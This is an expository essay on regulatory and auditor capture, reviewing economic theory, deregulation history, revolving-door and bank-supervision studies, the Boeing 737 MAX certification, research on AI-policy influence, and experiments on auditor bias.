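Being able to bribe the agency makes the firm worse off. In the example, the rent that an efficient firm earns when the agency finds nothing falls from about 9.1 to about 6.9, because Congress anticipates the side payment. Congress also sets the reward high enough to prevent any side payment. An investigator would therefore find no bribes, although the public would be paying for the possibility of bribery through rewards and slack contracts. Tirole compares observed collusion to the tip of an iceberg whose larger, hidden part is the set of rules that organizations adopt to prevent it. Slack contracts do not prove that capture is a threat, though, because some slack is worthwhile even with an incorruptible agency.

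Laffont and Tirole's model also gives a reason to doubt that opposing interests will keep a regulator honest. Groups restrain one another in Peltzman's theory because each has votes to offer, but here a group has influence only if it gains from Congress's ignorance, since the agency can offer only to withhold information. Consumers who want more output at a lower price gain from disclosure, so their ability to reward the agency has no effect on the outcome. Environmentalists who want less output from a polluting factory may gain from concealment, because the firm produces less under the weaker contract that Congress uses when it is uninformed. If they become better organized, Congress narrows the difference in output between the informed and uninformed contracts to reduce their gain from concealment, which also raises the firm's rent. The result reverses if Congress can do without an inefficient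 firm, because it may then shut that firm down, and an efficient firm can no longer earn rent by imitating an inefficient one.

These conclusions depend on conditions that real agencies may not meet. In the model, Congress serves the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification because interest groups also influence legislators. The probability of finding proof is fixed, but a real agency might search less when the reward for proof is small. If officials could invent evidence, a bonus for adverse reports would tempt them to accuse efficient and inefficient firms alike. This problem would also apply to raters of AI systems, whose judgements are often opinions without proof.

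The model is also limited because it assumes that the agency always knows when it is hiding something. Kay thinks the most common form of capture is honest, like the cultural capture described earlier, and attributes it to regulators' dependence on firms for information and their daily dealings with managers. Paying for reports doesn't address this form of capture, because the official sees nothing to report.

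### Deregulation as a test

In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States removed much of the regulation that Stigler had in mind, including many controls on prices and new competitors in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications. Carrigan and Coglianese find this hard to reconcile with a theory in which established firms acquire regulation as a barrier to entry, because those firms should have defended it. New consumer and environmental rules are also hard to reconcile with the theory, since Congress passed many of them over industry's opposition.

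Some historians of deregulation accept that the industry had captured the agencies. McDonnell's *What caused airline deregulation* summarizes Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's account, in which politicians used congressional oversight and public hearings to criticize regulators for protecting the industry. Economists supplied analysis, and reformers took over the agencies, as Alfred Kahn did at the Civil Aeronautics Board. This account fits the three-tier model better than Stigler's, because the industry had captured the supervisor but had not fully captured the principal.

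Defenders of the economic theory accepted that it had to pass this test. Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, set out to judge how well the theory had held up in light of deregulation. In a later essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, Peltzman answers partly from personal experience. In 1971 he worked on a White House plan to let railroads and trucks compete more freely. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, killed the plan, explaining that most members had truckers and a local branch of the truckers' union, the Teamsters, in their districts. Ford relaunched the same reform as president in 1975, and within about five years Congress had enacted every item on the 1971 agenda.

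By Peltzman's account, railroad regulation lost its support because its political costs and benefits had changed. It no longer produced rents for the railroads. The largest of them, the Penn Central, had gone bankrupt, and the federal budget was covering losses that had grown to several billion dollars. Inflation had also made it politically valuable to point to an industry with falling prices.

This explanation fits railroads better than trucking. Truckers and their unionized workers benefited most from the rules in 1971 and lobbied hard to keep them, but still lost. Their defeat can fit the theory if we add that other groups came to care more, but the theory then risks explaining any outcome after the fact. To avoid that, someone would have to measure the rents and each group's strength before the decision, and predict which regulations would survive.

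Peltzman concedes that the theory is better at explaining how agencies operate than why they begin or end. Industries often, perhaps mainly, resist new regulation, as they did in the Progressive Era, the New Deal and the 1970s. Once an agency exists, firms learn to deal with it and usually come to play a prominent part in its decisions. An industry's opposition to an agency's creation is therefore poor evidence that the agency will stay independent.

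## How regulated firms influence regulators in practice

Stigler and Peltzman explained why an industry can gain influence over its regulator, but said less about how that influence reaches the official who decides a case. Later researchers and official inquiries have looked at the jobs officials hope to get, the information firms supply, and the outlook officials and firms come to share.

### Future jobs

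People often move between agencies and the industries they regulate, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who hopes to work for a firm has a reason not to annoy it, but the same hope can also make the official tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) sets out both possibilities for lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. Private law firms defend companies against the SEC and often hire its lawyers. If these firms pay for expertise, an SEC lawyer who wants such a job has reason to master the rules and win large penalties to show skill. If they pay for contacts inside the agency, or to return past favours, the lawyer has reason to go easy on defendants and spend the time networking.

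To find out which motive was stronger, deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases of false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. Since 93% of cases end in a settlement, winning is a poor measure of effort, so the researchers recorded the damages, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

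SEC lawyers who later joined private firms won larger damages in cases that involved damages, but did not differ from their colleagues in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC, where their experience was worth most. With each additional case that the future employer had defended, damages rose by 28%, the likelihood of criminal proceedings by 6.8% and the likelihood of charges against the chief executive by 7.4%. The ablest lawyers may win more and get better offers, but deHaan and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because lawyers who left for other kinds of law firm had not been tougher. On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when the lawyer worked in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, or left for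 a firm with many former SEC staff.

However, the data include only cases the SEC filed. The agency does not name the companies it investigates without filing a case, so the data would miss a lawyer who did a future employer the largest possible favour by dropping the matter. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before an investigation reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of such favours by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which are hard to drop quietly, and found no difference in outcomes.

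Patents allow a more direct test because researchers can see refusals as well as grants. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, studied more than a million applications to the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office. Inventors usually apply through a law firm, and every letter between the office and the firm names both the examiner and the firm. The office sends each application to a small specialist unit and assigns it to an examiner there more or less at random, so examiners cannot pick easy applications from firms they like. A supervisor must approve the decision, but this is mostly a formality. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms whose applications they judged, often for much higher pay.

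Patent examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower estimate compares how each examiner treated their future employer with how they treated other firms, and adjusts for each firm's usual success rate, so it cannot be explained by generally lenient examiners or generally skilful firms.

An innocent explanation remains. An examiner might happen to receive good applications from a firm, grant them on their merits, and then want to work there. Several further results count against this:

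- Examiners were also lenient toward other firms in the postal district where they eventually took a job. Those firms were plausible employers but never hired them.
- The extra leniency toward future employers averaged about 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 in weak ones.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near the places where they had studied, and people tend to look for jobs near such places. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
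- Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents, a common measure of quality.

Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that examiners can be lenient without having made a deal with a firm. An examiner may only want to avoid irritating someone who will soon read their job application. Carpenter and Moss might not count this leniency as capture if the firms took no deliberate action, but it is corrector capture because the prospect of a job changed the examiner's judgement.

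The two studies conflict less than they appear to. deHaan and colleagues asked whether lawyers who would later leave were tougher in general, while Tabakovic and Wollmann asked whether examiners favoured particular firms. An official can be tough in general and still favour particular firms. Examiners who later left granted patents that received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, except where a future or likely employer was involved, which suggests that they worked carefully but made exceptions for those firms. The setting may also matter, because a lawyer on a large fraud case has an audience to impress, whereas hardly anyone who isn't directly involved notices a single patent.

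Neither result therefore settles what the revolving door does elsewhere. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) concludes that the practice is more desirable at some agencies than at others. Even at the SEC, Cox and Thomas called the research on enforcement staff inconclusive in *Revolving Elites* (2019). Tabakovic and Wollmann decline to recommend limits on later employment because such limits might keep talented people out of the patent office or remove a reason to work hard.

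### Information and delegated work

Many real agencies learn most of what they know from the firms they regulate, whereas Laffont and Tirole modelled an agency that might hide what it found. The best-documented case is the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

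The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part itself. The law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these representatives, subject to FAA oversight. They acted for the regulator while Boeing paid and promoted them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people.

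Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a minor system for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It then extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not know of it. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently.

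The fullest account is *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. The staff also obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the representatives who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

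Much of this was deception, which does not by itself prove capture. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. Delegation went further by giving Boeing influence over who did the checking and what they told the FAA. The House staff also described disputes over lightning protection on the 787 and the rudder cables of the 737 MAX in which the FAA had the relevant information and its managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

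The FAA's conduct after the first crash is harder to classify. In late 2018, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, and grounded it only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so. Leaving the aircraft in service after learning of the risk looks like capture. But the FAA expected a fix within months and had warned pilots how to respond, so the decision could also have been an honest but terrible misjudgement of the interim risk.

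A special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation reported in January 2020 that delegating approvals to manufacturers was effective, and that ending the practice would strain the FAA without making aircraft safer. The FAA is part of the department that appointed the committee, which is a reason to treat these findings with caution. Still, the safety record gives the committee some support, because flying became much safer over the decades in which manufacturers used delegated approval. The 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail, but one aircraft is not enough to establish how often it fails, or whether a larger FAA staff with less knowledge of the design would have caught the fault.

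### A shared outlook

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), a chapter in Carpenter and Moss's book, the law professor James Kwak described three ways cultural capture can happen. Regulators may see the people they supervise as part of their own group, look up to them as richer or cleverer, or know them socially and so hear their arguments more often. These influences matter most when the right answer is unclear, because a regulator who cannot tell which of two economic arguments is correct may judge them by who is making them.

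The SEC is a possible example. According to ProMarket, the agency's lawyers deal constantly with defence lawyers, who tend to be hostile to private lawsuits by shareholders, but seldom meet the lawyers who bring such suits. SEC staff might absorb that hostility without anyone having tried to persuade them. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the pattern of contact doesn't show that anyone's views changed.

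The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises some of the largest American banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its examiners had failed to act on the dangers. In interviews for Beim's 2009 report, staff said that people feared contradicting their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened criticism until little was left. One employee told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Examiners depended on bankers' goodwill for information and had become too deferential to them.

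The interviewees had watched the process from inside and had little reason to flatter their employer. But they were speaking after a disaster, when people look for someone who should have objected. The report also had no comparison group, so it could not show whether examiners at an agency without the same daily contact with bankers would also have missed the dangers. Fear of superiors can also silence examiners at an agency that the industry has not captured.

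### Two supervisors for the same bank

A better test would compare how two overseers judge the same firm. American banking law makes this possible because many state-chartered banks answer both to their state's banking department and to a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. After a 1994 law meant to reduce paperwork, state and federal supervisors began taking turns, with an examination every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used these rotations from 1996 to 2010 to measure how strict state and federal supervisors were.

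Each examination ends with a CAMELS grade from 1 (best) to 5. The grade summarizes a bank's capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash and its exposure to market risk. Among other consequences, a bank with a poor grade pays higher deposit insurance premiums, and regulators may refuse to let it merge.

The rotation makes it possible to separate the leniency of examiners from differences between banks, because different examiners grade the same bank on a fixed schedule. Comparing banks under different regulators would not do this, since a bank can choose its regulator by choosing its charter. A risky bank might have sought out a lenient supervisor, or lenient supervision might have made it risky. A bank's health may change between examinations, but it has no reason to be worse whenever the federal examiners are due. A consistent difference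 in grades across many banks and examinations must therefore come from the examiners.

Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners raised grades more often, partly undoing the federal downgrades. Some of those increases may have been deserved, since banks built up capital under federal supervision, so the downgrades are clearer evidence that federal examiners were stricter. Federal and state examiners differed most on management grades, which leave the most room for judgement. Banks also improved some of their figures as a federal examination approached. If this made them look healthier to federal examiners, the true difference in strictness is larger than the measured one.

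The rotation shows which supervisor was more lenient but not whose grades were more accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at later outcomes. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures and more banks that could not repay government rescue money. A wider gap between a bank's state and federal grades also predicted its later failure. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the rotation, since states with lenient examiners may differ from others in other ways, but they suggest that leniency delayed fixes to banks' problems.

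The researchers then considered two benign explanations for the state examiners' softness, but neither explains why those examiners would reverse federal downgrades. The state might do a quick check before the federal agency does a thorough one. Or one agency might act friendly and the other strict, so that bankers confide in the friendlier one. The gap between the agencies also widened when the local economy was weak, which is when a sensible division of labour would call for the most thorough examinations.

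Local unemployment had the largest effect of the factors the researchers tested, presumably because state officials care about the local economy and see the harm to nearby businesses when they restrict a bank's lending. Shortages of money and skilled staff in state departments also mattered. The researchers found no support for corruption, which they defined to include hopes of a future job in banking.

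The abstract of a 2012 version of *Inconsistent Regulators* listed "regulatory capture by industry constituents" among the explanations for differences between states. The published version (2014) instead refers to the different weight that regulators give to local economic conditions, and finds no support for self-interest. The distinction matters because an official who spares a bank to protect local jobs may be serving a public interest, although a narrow one. It would be capture if the bank had convinced the official that the town's survival depended on its own, but exam grades cannot show whether that happened. The study also cannot detect any leniency that state and federal examiners share. It covers mostly smaller banks that began with one of the two best grades, so it cannot test what Beim heard about New York's largest banks.

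### How much of this has reached AI policy

Researchers have reported all three channels in AI policy, but with weaker methods. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts about how industry influences American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in nine. The status of technology executives and engineers, one of Kwak's mechanisms, came up in seven.

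In the interviews, one expert complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models, when the industry still commonly released such details. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the European Union's AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door was already a serious problem, though several expected it to grow once there were rules to interpret. None thought regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described in finance.

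Interviews suit this subject because much lobbying happens in private, and the experts included current and former congressional staff. But a count of interviews measures how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies use it or whether it changes a law. The interviewers also did not choose the experts at random, and they showed each one a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some answers.

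In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture and recorded 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate and research were among the most common, along with breaking existing laws or interpreting them in contentious ways. The most frequent justification, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

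The results depended strongly on how the researchers found the articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had chosen for its relevance to AI regulation and its capture, and took the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters reports. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%. The categories also left room for disagreement. Two people labelled each article separately, and before discussion they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35. They then settled most differences by consensus.

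Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or identify its causes. Their list of tactics is also wider than the definition of corrector capture, because it includes hyping a technology and disregarding the law, which a company can do without changing any regulator's judgement. The study is useful as a catalogue of tactics that reporters have noticed and as a guide to where to look for capture.

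Testing whether those tactics work would require data like the patent or banking data, covering many comparable decisions by officials with different levels of exposure to the industry. No such data could exist when Wei and colleagues held their interviews in early 2024, because the United States, Britain and the European Union were not yet enforcing rules for general-purpose AI.

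## Why auditors come to depend on the companies they audit

An auditor depends on the company it judges for its fee, which gives it a motive to be lenient. This puts it in a more awkward position than a patent examiner, who may only hope that a law firm will offer a job one day. Researchers disagree about how often the motive affects auditors' judgment and whether auditors notice when it does.

### What an auditor certifies, and for whom

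A company's managers prepare its accounts, and their pay often rises with the profit they report. American law therefore requires every company with publicly traded shares to hire an outside auditor. The auditor examines the accounts and judges whether they present the company's finances fairly and follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard American rules. The auditor issues an unqualified or "clean" opinion if they do, a qualified opinion if they do with a stated exception, an adverse opinion if they do not, and a disclaimer if the auditor cannot reach a view. An auditor who seriously doubts that the company will last another year adds a going-concern warning.

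Reynolds and Francis note in *Does Size Matter?* (2000) that the SEC does not accept accounts with a qualified or adverse opinion. A company whose auditor objects must therefore change the accounts, persuade the auditor or find another one, and outsiders seldom see the disagreement.

Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company pays for it. In a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, Chief Justice Warren Burger called the auditor a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to a company's creditors and shareholders. At the time, managers generally chose the auditor and could dismiss it at will. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, gave that power to an audit committee of directors who are supposed to be independent of management. Clements, Neill and Stovall (2012), in *Inherent Conflicts Of Interest In The Accounting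 Profession*, interviewed an audit manager at one of the four largest accounting firms, who said that executives still had considerable influence over the choice of auditor and sometimes contested the fees. This is one person's experience, but the company does still pay the auditor.

Accountants distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance. Auditors are independent in fact if they aim only at accuracy. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable investor who knew the circumstances would trust them to be impartial, which is roughly the test the SEC adopted in 2000. An auditor whose cousin runs the client may judge the accounts soundly and still look compromised, while an auditor with no visible ties may lack independence in fact because they fear losing the fee.

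Auditors need to appear independent because investors will not rely on audits they distrust, but reforms that improve appearances may leave the underlying problem in place. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that the profession has often responded to scandals with such reforms. For example, they complain that Sarbanes-Oxley makes the partner in charge of an audit step aside after five years but lets the same accounting firm keep the client indefinitely.

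### What a client is worth

In two papers published in 1981, including *Auditor size and audit quality*, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo explained why an auditor might give in to a client and why a large firm might not. She defined audit quality as the market's assessment of the probability that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. Dependence on the client mainly makes an auditor less likely to report a breach it has discovered.

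A company's first audit by a new firm costs more than later ones because the staff must learn how the business works. Suppose the first audit costs 120 and each later one costs 90. Several firms compete for the contract, and each expects to keep it for five years. If we ignore interest and profit, the lowest annual fee that covers the total cost of 480 is 96. At that fee, the winner loses 24 in the first year and earns 6 above cost in each of the next four. Those later earnings are quasi-rents, what an auditor earns from an existing client beyond the cost of serving it. If the client leaves after two years, the auditor has lost 18 overall. The client can therefore put pressure on the auditor by threatening to leave.

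Simunic and Stein (1986) object in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* that nobody had shown auditors' learning costs to be large. This weakens DeAngelo's explanation of low first-year fees, but an auditor who profits from a continuing client, for whatever reason, still stands to lose that profit if the client leaves.

DeAngelo is optimistic because an auditor caught hiding one client's errors may lose its other clients too. The quasi-rents from those clients act as a "collateral bond", a sum the auditor stands to lose if it cheats. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, likewise treats income from many different clients as the key private incentive for good auditing.

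A simplified version shows how much the number of clients matters. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients and finds a serious error in the accounts of one of them. Candour costs it that client. Concealment keeps the client, but with probability p the truth comes out, and a share s of the other n − 1 clients then leave. Candour pays when

p·s·(n − 1) > 1.

If an auditor would lose a client by reporting its error, whether the auditor gains by concealing the error depends on how many other clients it has. If the chance of exposure is 5% and half the other clients would then leave, an auditor with 100 clients can expect to lose about 2.5 clients by concealing the error, so it does better to report it. An auditor with three clients can expect to lose only 0.05 of a client, so it does better to conceal it. The expected losses from reporting and concealing are equal at 41 clients.

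Even when a large firm meets this condition, one of its partners may not. A partner with only one client has no others to lose, so the left side of the condition is zero however likely exposure is. The firm has to supply the missing incentive, for instance by tying the partner's pay to the firm's reputation, but some firms have rewarded partners for selling services instead. Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores, overstated its earnings by $985 million over three years before it filed for bankruptcy protection in 1992, and its auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, failed to detect the fraud. Investors who sued the auditor and won contended that the partner in charge, Gregory Finerty, was eager for business after missing extra profit-sharing because he hadn't sold enough of the firm's services. Finerty then began selling services to relatives and associates of Phar-Mor's president.

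The condition also assumes that other clients would leave a disgraced auditor. Clients that were paying for investors' trust in the auditor would leave, but a company with something to hide might find the auditor's record attractive. On the other hand, the condition leaves out lawsuits, which make concealment more expensive.

To test whether dependence makes auditors lenient, Reynolds and Francis looked at local offices, which sign up clients and issue the opinions. At each of the five biggest accounting firms, even the largest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales of the firm's clients, but within a local office the average client made up about 8%. The 499 offices in the study had an average of 13.5 publicly traded clients. With the invented values of p and s above, an office of that size would do better to conceal.

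Reynolds and Francis found the opposite. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow in 1996, those that were large relative to their auditor's office were more likely to receive a going-concern warning. In the wider sample, large clients also had less freedom to adjust their reported earnings. They suggest that offices fear the lawsuits and bad publicity that follow a failed audit of a prominent company. On this explanation, p and the cost of exposure rise with the client's importance, whereas the simple version of the condition holds them fixed. But the study assumes that auditors judge their small clients objectively, so it could not detect leniency toward all clients. It also cannot show what happens to an individual partner within an office.

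### Moral seduction

In DeAngelo's model, the auditor knows the truth and calculates whether to report it. Max Bazerman, Kimberly Morgan and George Loewenstein argued in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997) that bias usually enters earlier, while the auditor is still interpreting the evidence, so an honest auditor may believe the slanted conclusion they report.

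Their main evidence came from experiments in which people read the same documents from a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Each person played the plaintiff or the defendant, tried to negotiate a settlement, and privately predicted what a judge had already decided to award. Plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than defendants did, and pairs whose predictions were far apart were less likely to settle. Neither paying people for accurate predictions nor having them write an essay arguing the other side's case measurably reduced the bias. Participants who were told about the bias expected their opponents to show it but did not expect to show it themselves. The bias shrank substantially when people learned their role only after reading the documents, which suggests that the bias had affected how people read them.

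An auditor knows from the start which company has hired it. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein think several features of auditing make the bias worse. Auditors know the managers whom an adverse opinion would hurt, but not the investors whom a false one would hurt. Objecting causes problems for the auditor immediately, while staying quiet may never cause any. Accounting rules are also often vague enough to support the convenient answer.

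Moore, Tetlock and colleagues call the gradual build-up of such pressures "moral seduction" and describe how it might happen over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts a practice that the rules barely allow. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third year, the auditor approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix them before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are both hiding what they have done. Nobody planned this, but it is corrector capture because the relationship with the client has changed what the auditor will accept.

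If this account is right, investigators who look for a corrupt bargain will usually find nothing. At SEC hearings in 2000, accounting executives and lobbyists pointed out that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted even one audit. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues reply that an auditor who never intended to cheat would not write an incriminating memo. This is a fair answer, but it also means that investigators cannot use the absence of such memos to distinguish an unconsciously biased auditor from an impartial one. Researchers can use experiments to distinguish them.

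### Testing the bias

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave five hard accounting problems to 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. In one problem, a sporting goods retailer counted all its membership fees, including those for lifetime memberships, as income in the year it received them. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor considering buying into the company. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor.

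That difference is modest, but an imaginary employer was enough to produce it. The auditors were also on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the two groups' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly. The experiment also doesn't show which group was right, since someone advising an investor may have reasons to be too cautious.

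A second experiment tested whether people could set the bias aside when paid to do so. The researchers recruited 112 members of the public and put them in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each. Everyone read the same information. After giving their public advice, the agents wrote valuations that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Each agent earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of finance and accounting professors had settled on.

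The bias persisted in the agents' private valuations of the company, which averaged $17.6 million among sellers' agents and $9.8 million among buyers' agents. The agents knew that their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents that it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only an eighth of the gap.

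The experimenters also varied how the agents were paid. Some received a fixed $9, some were paid according to how well their side did in the negotiation, and some could receive up to $10 in future business if their principal was pleased with them. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations. In a third experiment, again with 112 people, the experimenters paid every agent the fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew the person they advised. Sellers' agents still gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who had chatted with their principal were not significantly more biased than those who had never met theirs. When offered a bet on their own accuracy, 57% of the agents took it, though only 25% had come close enough to win.

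These results suggest that taking someone's side can bias a person even without a financial reason. They are weaker evidence that money doesn't matter, because each experiment had only 56 agents across three conditions. The reward for accuracy was also small, and no one risked a lawsuit or their career. Agents who had just given partisan advice may have wanted to stay consistent with it, although Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman reply that working auditors would feel the same pressure.

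Bazerman told the SEC in his testimony, *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, that attempts to deter an unconscious bias are "doomed to failure". The experiments do not support a claim that strong. The results of Reynolds and Francis also count against it if their explanation is right, because the auditors they studied seem to have been stricter where a mistake would have harmed them more. An auditor who fears a lawsuit might gather more evidence or ask a colleague to check a decision, and can do either without noticing any bias.

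The psychological account also drew criticism from within accounting research. *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing* (Nelson, 2006) argued that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had paid too little attention to how recent reforms change the behaviour of audited companies as well as auditors. Sarbanes-Oxley, for instance, makes chief executives answerable for their company's accounts. If they submit fewer doubtful figures as a result, a biased auditor has fewer chances to do harm. Nelson wanted more research before any further reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect a profitable system. Nelson could be right about companies even if the industry finds the argument useful, but fewer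 doubtful figures would only make failed audits rarer, not make auditors more independent.

### The dispute over consulting fees

Accounting firms also sell their audit clients other services, such as tax advice and computer systems. By 1999 these non-audit services brought the major firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. An auditor who offended a client could therefore lose much more than the audit fee. In 2000 the SEC proposed banning many of these services for audit clients, but after heavy lobbying it settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors, which gave researchers data to study.

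Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, compared the fees companies paid their auditors with signs that the companies were manipulating their profits. (This is Karen Nelson, not the Nelson who criticized the psychological account.) The signs included profits that only just beat expectations and large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between reported earnings and cash flow, such as sales that customers haven't paid for yet, and the discretionary part is the part that can't be predicted from the company's ordinary business using a statistical model. Both signs were more common where non-audit fees were high and less common where audit fees were high. Share prices fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees.

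Other researchers soon disputed these findings. According to *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* (Brown, Falaschetti and Orlando, 2008), Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew argued in 2003 that the link with accruals was spurious and questioned whether the fall in share prices was statistically significant. Their own study found a negligible market response to the proportion of fees from non-audit work.

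*Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements* (Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz, 2004) used restatements, or corrections to published accounts, as a more concrete sign of bad accounts. It compared companies that had to restate accounts published between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that did not. Companies that paid their auditor more to design financial computer systems or do internal audits were not significantly more likely to restate. Restatements were more likely among companies that paid more for some unspecified services, and less likely among those that bought more tax services.

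David Larcker and Scott Richardson studied more than 5,000 annual observations of companies from 2000 and 2001. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they found a link between non-audit fees and unusual accounting in only 8.5% of their sample, mostly small companies with few institutional investors and large holdings by insiders. They also measured dependence more directly, as the share of an accounting firm's revenue that came from each client. Accounting firms were more careful with the clients they depended on most. Like Reynolds and Francis, Larcker and Richardson attribute this to auditors' concern for their reputation.

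Some of the researchers who found little harm had a conflict of interest. Francis and Palmrose held professorships named after large accounting firms, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers respectively. This is a good reason for others to repeat the work, but not a reason to dismiss it.

### Why the fee data cannot settle it

These studies measured auditors' independence only indirectly, through the companies' accounts, which also depend on the honesty of the managers and the nature of the business. A fast-growing company, for example, may have large accruals and also need a lot of consulting, so the two could be correlated even if every auditor were incorruptible. Restatements have a different weakness, because a company restates its accounts only after someone finds an error. If an auditor successfully helps to hide an error, the company is recorded as having sound accounts.

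Fees are also a poor measure of what the auditor stands to lose. DeAngelo's argument concerns the auditor's profit, and a large consulting contract may be much less profitable than a small one. Companies also have some choice about how to label their fees. Cato Institute's *Can Fee Disclosure Be Trusted* observes that companies disclosed their 2002 fees twice, and that the second disclosure used new, vaguer categories at a time when public suspicion of consulting had given companies more reason to present the payments as audit fees.

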